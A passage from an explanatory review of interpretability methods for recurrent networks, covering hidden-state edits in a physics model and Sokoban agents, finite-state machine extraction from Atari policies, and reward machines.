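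The controls included making no edit, moving the hidden state equally far in a random direction, editing the wrong disc and editing at the wrong step. All met their criteria, and the random edits failed on all three new models. The wrong-disc control is especially useful because it uses the same kind of edit as the original, so its failure shows that the original edit did more than disturb the model.

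The directions and formula fitted at step 7 worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three models. They could also change both velocity components of a disc at once, although Liu and Chen had fitted them only to single changes. The median pass rate for these double edits was 90.1%, compared with 97.0% when the model observed the new velocities.

Edits to position failed. When Liu and Chen tried to shift a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, the predictions of all three development models passed the basic test at every size, but they also passed with random edits and with no edit. None of the models passed the test of whether the edit was specific to the right disc. The thresholds may explain these results. The typical spread of a position is between 0.56 and 0.69, so ignoring a shift of 0.20 gives a scaled error of at most 0.36, which would usually have passed if Liu and Chen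 used the same thresholds here. In that case, the result is weak evidence about whether position can be edited, and larger shifts would be a better test.

The successful edits spread from their four directions into the rest of the hidden state. In a linear approximation of the model's update, only about 1.6% of an edit's squared effect remained in those directions after one step. The approximation may exaggerate the spread because it rescales directions in which the state barely moves. Even so, a plot along the four directions could show the edit nearly vanishing after one step while its effect on the predictions lasted for twelve.

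By Li and colleagues' criteria, the model's representation of velocity is causal, but neither learned nor emergent. The model receives the velocities as input at step 7 and has to output them.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues studied a case that satisfies those two conditions better. Their agent learned Sokoban by trial and error, and no part of it was trained to predict the board. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board, and it updates every layer three times before each move.

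The small trained probes described earlier read the 32 numbers for one square. One set predicts whether the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or whether no box will leave it again. Another set does the same for the agent's next step onto the square. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later in the episode. The representation counts as learned because the baseline given only the raw board did much worse. It also appears to be emergent, because the output contains only the next move and an estimate of future reward.

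Bush and colleagues mapped the routes by drawing the answers as arrows on all the squares. They did this after successive updates and saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. When they added a wall across a route, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed in three of the five published examples.

They also built levels to test whether the network uses extra time to extend its routes. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearer target is the obvious move, but it blocks the corridor. With a corridor 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without waiting. With 14 squares, it had to wait three steps before its first move to solve at least half. During the wait, the decoded route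 extended backward from the far end, and the planned first push changed when the route reached the entrance. Like a scripted trajectory, this test links a change inside the network to a situation the investigator chose, but it doesn't show that the decoded route causes the move.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test that, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long path for one box. The agent normally chooses the short path in both sets.

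A trained probe has a vector of 32 weights for each of its five answers. Adding one of these vectors to a square's 32 numbers pushes the probe towards the corresponding answer. At every step, Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to squares on the short path. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long path until the agent or box had taken it. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long path.

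| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's path, trained probes | Box's path, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes had untrained weights, scaled to make edits of similar size. They still made the agent take the long path in about 30% of cases. Success rates across the five random probes had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some must have worked often and others hardly at all. Disturbing the squares on the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the edit contains.

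A stricter control would add the vector for a wrong answer to the same squares. But the trained probes beat the random ones by 60 to 71 points on the agent's path, which is strong evidence that the content of the edit matters. The evidence is weaker for the box's path in the first layer, where the gap is 25 points.

### Quantities that the agent represents but barely uses

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own agent with the same basic design and tested edits on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Each edit was the smallest change that raised a trained probe's score for the desired answer to a set value. For directions, the edit also set the scores of the other answers to zero. The table compares how well the probes predicted each quantity with how often an edit changed the agent's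 action as intended. The prediction score is F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

| Quantity | Prediction score | Edits that worked | At least one of three alternatives worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

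A trained probe predicts the next box fairly well, but editing that information in the hidden state rarely changes what the agent does. Only editing the directions of the boxes has a strong effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent resists edits that would leave a box stuck, so in the last column they also count a case as a success if any of three alternatives works. But three independent tries at the rates in the previous column would succeed 87%, 20%, 16% and 13% of the time, which is close to the reported figures. The higher numbers may mostly reflect the extra tries, and they don't show that stuck boxes explain the failures.

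The 7.1% for the agent's direction doesn't necessarily contradict the result of Bush and colleagues, who redirected the agent in over 90% of their levels. They edited a whole path, repeated the edit at every step, and used levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by either path. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time on harder levels.

### How the weights build a route

A later study of the 2024 network explains another part of the difference. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's weights and its individual *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store routes. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. The network builds routes in four stages:

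1. *Start.* Weights from the input place positive values near boxes, targets and the agent.
2. *Extend.* Other weights pass these values to neighbouring squares, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights allow turns.
3. *Prune.* Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it.
4. *Choose.* If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

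Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage by deleting the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both then stayed active. They also erased what all the route channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't explain the difference.

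Editing the channels directly also succeeded more often than editing along a trained probe's weights, with rates of 86.3% versus 82.5% for boxes and 53.2% versus 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that trained probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes give weight to channels that only correlate with the route. They add that the agent's own direction matters only when it isn't pushing a box, which would lower the success rate on ordinary levels but not on an open path.

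The mechanism is also relevant to a disagreement about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues interpret the changing routes as evidence that it evaluates plans. The 2024 study looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none. According to the 2025 study, a blocked route disappears because negative values spread along it, and the network tends to select a shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. The network can therefore eliminate bad routes and favor short ones without scoring each complete plan. The 2025 study found the main parts of this mechanism in four other trained networks.

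### A change in the output is not enough

An edit to a model's hidden state should produce the intended result, not just change the output. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) trained probes on two world models of Atari games: IRIS, a transformer that predicts images as sequences of discrete codes, and DIAMOND, which generates images by removing noise. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, while probes of the raw pixels failed. The paddle's position could be recovered almost perfectly from both models, but also from the pixels, so it doesn't count as a learned representation in Li and colleagues' sense.

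Zhang then shifted the internal state of one IRIS layer along the trained probes' directions and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. The size of the shift had a correlation of about 0.97 with the size of the change, for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

That conclusion is too strong. KL grows with the square of a small shift in any direction that affects the output, and for evenly spaced shifts starting at zero, the correlation between a number and its square is also about 0.97. A random direction could therefore give the same result, and Zhang doesn't report testing one. The test also doesn't check whether the predicted ball moves the intended distance. Decoding the next image and measuring the ball's position would be a better test. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along a single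 direction is a coarse intervention.

### What an edit can get wrong

An edit may put the network in a state it never reaches in a real run. In the 2024 Sokoban study, strong edits sometimes made the agent act at random, while weak ones had no effect. Building edits from differences between real runs, as Liu and Chen did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Copying the entire hidden state from another run avoids the risk, but the result is trivial, because with the same inputs the network must continue exactly as it did in that run.

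Changing only part of the state can also leave the rest inconsistent with the edit. The 2024 study suggests this as one reason the Sokoban agent usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped, since the numbers for other squares still encoded the old route. The mechanism in the weights makes this likely because the network extends routes from neighbouring squares several times before each move. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the edited quantity may matter even if the network restores it before it can affect the next move.

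An LSTM can similarly restore information from its cell state. If an investigator edits only the hidden state, the old information may return at the next update, so the cell state needs editing too.

The Key model that rewards an agent without the key would suit such a test. It carries only four numbers from step to step, two in the hidden state and two in the cell state. An investigator could record these numbers during ordinary visits to the treasure without the key, restart the network from each recorded set, and keep the agent's position fixed. If every restart drifted into the "key, inside" region, the network would probably have no stable state at that position to represent an agent without the key. If some restarts did not drift, comparing them with the others would show which of the four numbers start the drift.

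## Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks

If a network's memory has only a few stable states, an investigator can use a table instead of a plot of its hidden state. A *finite-state machine* has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. The Key task needs a machine with two states. Each cell in the table below gives the next state, then the reward.

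| Current state | In the key zone | In the treasure zone | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Key, 0 | No key, 0 | No key, 0 |
| Key | Key, 0 | Key, 1 | Key, 0 |

Anyone can check all six cells. In the treasure zone, the "no key" state leads back to itself, so an agent without the key earns nothing however long it waits. A scripted trajectory can show this only for as many steps as it contains.

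A coloured plot of hidden states contains most of a finite-state machine's transition table. Each region becomes a row, each kind of input becomes a column, and each recorded move between regions fills in a cell. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an exact version of this method. It gives every possible input sequence its own state, then merges the states of sequences that lead to the same hidden vector, because the network will respond identically to any later input. Trained networks seldom reach exactly the same vector twice, so a practical method also needs a rule for which similar vectors to treat as one.

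### Quantising a recurrent policy

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) used a five-step method to extract finite-state machines from recurrent policies, which output actions instead of rewards.

1. *Record.* Run the trained policy and save its hidden states, along with the features it computes from each observation.
2. *Quantise.* Train two autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. One compresses the hidden states and the other the features. Every number in the compressed code must be −1, 0 or 1.
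3. *Insert.* Put both autoencoders into the policy, so that its memory passes through a code at every step. If the score drops, fine-tune the result to match the original policy's action probabilities.
4. *Tabulate.* Run the new policy and record each code for the memory, the observation code that followed, the next memory code and the action.
5. *Merge.* Combine states that have the same action and equivalent successors, and combine observations that have identical effects.

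Each number in a code is 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), rounded to −1, 0 or 1. The slopes of the two terms cancel at x = 0, so the function is flat there, which helps the network settle on 0 as well as on −1 and 1. A code of 64 such numbers has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the Pong policy used fewer than 400 of them.

Koul and colleagues first tried tasks for which the correct machine was known. In one set, the agent has to name which of four modes is active. In the first version it can read the mode from the observation, in the second it has to count steps, and in the third it has to do both. They extracted four machines per version, using different code sizes. Eleven of the 12 shrank to the smallest correct machine, which has four states in the first version and ten in the others. The remaining one had 50 states and was 98% accurate.

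They also used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. The machines had between 13 and 518 states before merging, and most had between two and five afterwards. There were failures on two grammars. On one, a machine kept 115 states, while another code size gave four. On the other, the machines had 11 and 12 states, although tracking a difference modulo 3, as the grammar requires, takes only three. The machine was too large in all these failures, which at least makes them easy to notice.

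### Six Atari games

Nobody knew the correct machines for the Atari policies, whose hidden states had 32 numbers. The ranges below cover four code sizes per game.

| Game | Network's score | States before merging | States after merging | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 97–100 |
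| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,040–1,430 |

Merging never changed the score, so the losses came from quantising. They were large in two games, Breakout (about half the score) and Space Invaders (21% to 43%). Koul and colleagues traced them to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The extracted machine doesn't press it, so the game times out, and a reader would not suspect this failure from inspecting the machine's eight states.

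Some of the machines are easy to read. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state is, so Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy doesn't need memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so its actions can't depend on the screen. It plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop. The Freeway policy always moves up.

### Whether the machine explains the policy

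The Pong result may reflect the sparseness of the table more than the policy. With about 380 states and 370 observations, the table has about 140,000 cells, and a game that unfolds the same way every time fills very few of them. The merging method can treat an empty cell as compatible with anything. If almost every observation occurs after only one state, all the states with the same action can merge, and the number of states falls to the number of actions. Pong had three actions, and three of its four machines had three states.

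Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states also hides what they mean. Frames from quite different moments in Pong all led into one state. They therefore started from the unmerged machines and looked for *decision points*, the states whose successor depends on the observation. In one Pong machine, a decision point led into one of three loops of actions at the start of each round, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

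Danesh and colleagues then removed branches one at a time and kept each removal if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games they studied, this removed every decision point and left a fixed sequence of actions that scored at least as well. The same kind of Pong policy can therefore be described as reactions that need no memory or as a memorised sequence that needs no screen input. Both descriptions fit because the game never varies, and neither predicts how the network would respond to something new.

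Tasks with random variation gave different results. On CartPole, pruning left four states and two decision points, and the machine moved the cart mainly according to the speed and angle of the pole. On Lunar Lander, one machine had 1,426 states, and pruning removed only 11 of its 195 decision points. Merging reduced it to 41 states, but its score fell from 180 to 165, and a second machine's score fell from 205 to 147. New landings probably reached cells that had been empty during recording and that merging had filled without evidence. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes mostly used different states, and the machines were too large to analyse.

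An extracted machine can still be useful as a replacement for the network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot et al., 2026) trains recurrent policies on planning problems with known rules, then trains a second network, with a small discrete memory, to imitate them. Because the rules are known, a program can calculate the resulting controller's expected score instead of estimating it from simulations. On one problem with 117,000 environment states, the recurrent policy averaged −12.56 and a controller with three memory states averaged −12.71.

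The loss was larger when one controller had to handle thousands of variants of an environment. In one such problem, the gap between the controller and the recurrent policy grew as the policy improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues repeated the imitation without restricting the memory to discrete states, so the restriction had caused it. The calculated scores apply only to the controller, and the original network may behave differently.

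### When clusters match the true states

Extraction usually relies on the assumption that similar hidden states have similar meanings. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this assumption on 59 tasks defined by known machines with up to 12 states, most of them randomly generated. They trained 1,416 networks of four types and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They ran about 2,000 new sequences through each network and its known machine together, and labelled each of roughly 10,000 hidden states with the machine's state at that point. For LSTMs, they included the cell state in the hidden state.

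They scored each cluster by its *ambiguity*, the entropy of the true states within it, scaled from 0 (a single true state) to 1 (an even mixture of all of them). In a task with two states, a cluster that is 90% one state and 10% the other scores 0.47.

Methods given the true labels did well. Logistic regression, which draws flat boundaries between classes, separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. A real extraction has no labels, so it needs a method that can group points without them. The common method *k-means*, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, grouped the states perfectly in 58% of networks when k was eight times the true number of states. Its ambiguity averaged 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case.

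Allowing more clusters makes a perfect score easier to get and less meaningful. With one setting, another method got a perfect score in 99% of networks, but it sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 points. If every point had its own cluster, the ambiguity would be zero, but the table would be useless.

Clusters matched best in GRUs and in accurate networks. K-means was perfect in 90 of the 95 networks that started training close to a hand-built solution and reached 100% accuracy. Training for longer may help too. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) found that if they kept training a network after it had learned its task perfectly, its hidden states became more compressed and extraction became easier. They merged two states only if the network gave the same answer in both and the hidden vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

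All of these tasks have a small, finite set of true states, so they are the most favourable cases for clustering.

### Charge levels and slow drifts

The Myhill-Nerode theorem gives the number of states a machine needs. As Marzouk (2020) explains in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, two histories belong to the same class if every continuation leads to the same answer from both. A finite machine can be exact only if there are finitely many classes, and the smallest exact machine has one state per class.

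In the Charger task, the charge rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, so it has 51 possible levels. One step at the treasure distinguishes any two of them, so an exact machine needs 51 states. If the charge could rise by any amount, no finite machine would be exact.

Using fewer, wider states causes problems even when approximate rewards would be acceptable. If each state covers ten charging steps, nine of every ten steps lead back to the same state and one leads to the next. If the investigator keeps only the most common successor for each state, the machine never charges. If the machine instead moves up with a probability of 0.1, it takes ten steps on average to leave each state, but with a standard deviation of 9.5, so it no longer counts charging steps reliably.

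The same rule can hide an error. Suppose that a hidden state takes 40 steps at the treasure to drift from "no key" to "key", much as in the Key model that rewards an agent without the key. Of the 40 recorded transitions, 39 lead back to "no key", so keeping only the most common successor produces the correct two-state table and hides the error. A chain of 40 narrow states would preserve the error, but the machine would no longer be small.

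Merrill and Tsilivis point out that LSTMs can learn to count, which requires more than finite memory, and suggest extracting machines with a built-in counter from them. Such a machine might suit a charge level, but it would help with a drift only if the investigator already suspected that the network was counting something.

### Empty cells and queries

Extraction can reveal transitions that nobody thought to script, because it tabulates everything in the recorded runs. But a cell of the table stays empty if its combination of state and input never occurred. Recordings from the random agents in the Key task, for example, would contain almost no long waits at the treasure. Rare situations can also be lost before the table is built. Koul and colleagues had the policy choose some actions at random to make the training data for their Atari autoencoders more varied, but the Breakout machine still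 missed the fire button.

Another approach is to choose new inputs while building the machine. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with the L* algorithm, which uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* runs one sequence through the network to see whether the network accepts it. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed machine agrees with the network on every sequence, and returns a counterexample if not. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that equivalence queries are generally intractable to answer.

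Weiss and colleagues approximated the equivalence query, which checks whether a proposed machine matches the network. They compared the proposed machine with a rougher one built from regions of the network's hidden state, starting with very few regions. When the two machines disagree about a sequence, running the network on that sequence shows which one is wrong. If it is the proposed machine, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions are too coarse and one of them has to be split.

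They tried this on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, which had made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. The search found in 1.6 seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the search could not produce a useful finite-state machine for this network. After about three minutes it proposed one with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training examples, and then it ran out of time.

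This search could also miss a slow drift, because it explores each region from a single hidden state and doesn't continue from a region it has already visited. If one step at the treasure leaves the hidden state in the same region, nothing would lead the search to try 40 steps. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two machines doesn't guarantee agreement with the network.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) came closer to a guarantee. They trained small recurrent networks to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited grid. Some networks trained to add numbers of up to three digits could add 5,000-digit numbers correctly, which takes about 50 million steps. To extract a machine, Papazov and colleagues linked all hidden states within a small distance of each other and treated each linked group as one state of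 the machine. If this produced contradictory transitions that merging could not resolve, they halved the distance and started again. In the example they plot, the machine stopped changing after 23 trajectories.

They then proved that the extracted machines are correct for inputs of any length. The proof applies to the network only if no further trajectory would change the machine, an assumption they supported with tests but did not prove. Testing alone can't settle whether such systems are correct for inputs of any length. They proved that no general procedure can calculate an input length up to which testing would be enough. They also constructed a faulty addition machine with 14 states, three more than the correct one. It matches the correct machine on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones.

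### Building the machine into the reward

A *reward machine* avoids extraction by using a finite-state machine as the reward function's memory from the start. Its inputs are labels for events, such as "found equipment" or "reached the marketplace", and each transition gives a reward. An agent that observes the machine's state along with its surroundings can use ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent can also learn faster, because the machine specifies the reward a step would have earned from each machine state. A single step can therefore update the agent's estimates for all of those states.

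When nobody can write the reward machine in advance, an algorithm can infer it from the rewards, but noise makes this difficult. If the price of platinum varies, the same events may earn 1.08 one day and 1.13 the next. An ordinary reward machine gives each transition a fixed reward, so either no machine fits both results or the algorithm adds states to explain the difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* gives each transition a distribution of rewards instead. Its algorithm keeps the current machine until a reward differs from the expected value by more than a known noise limit. It then adjusts the expected values or, if that is not enough, searches for the smallest machine that fits all such cases.

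This method finds the best behaviour in the limit, but only if noise doesn't hide the differences between rewards. Suppose gold earns between 0.9 and 1.1 and platinum between 1.0 and 1.2. The noise limit is 0.1, so a single expected value can cover a range of 0.2. The two rewards together span 0.3, so the method can eventually tell them apart. If platinum earned between 0.95 and 1.05 instead, its average would equal gold's and confusing them would do no harm. The method fails when a narrow range lies inside a wide one with a different average.

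The user also has to supply the event labels. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removed this requirement by training a network to convert coordinates or images into symbols while also learning the machine's transitions and rewards. In navigation tasks, agents that used these machines generally earned more reward than agents with ordinary recurrent networks, especially when they had to avoid certain items. Dewidar and Umili set the number of symbols to the task's true number, which a user often wouldn't know. Results were similar with 5 states and with 30. The results are rewards earned during training, so they don't show whether the learned machine matches the task. Someone also still has to work out what each learned symbol means.

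Both methods learn from a reward at every step, whereas Early and colleagues had only the total reward for each trajectory. Reward machines also have no continuous memory, so they need many states to track a charge level unless the agent's observations include it.

A machine with definite transitions can't drift. Dewidar and Umili's machine can still drift somewhat, because it learns a probability for each transition. If "no key" leads back to "no key" with a probability of 0.99 at each step, and "key" is permanent, only 37% of the probability remains on "no key" after 100 steps. Lowering a temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Papazov and colleagues used a penalty for the same purpose in some of their networks, and reduced the probability of the second most likely option to about one in ten million.
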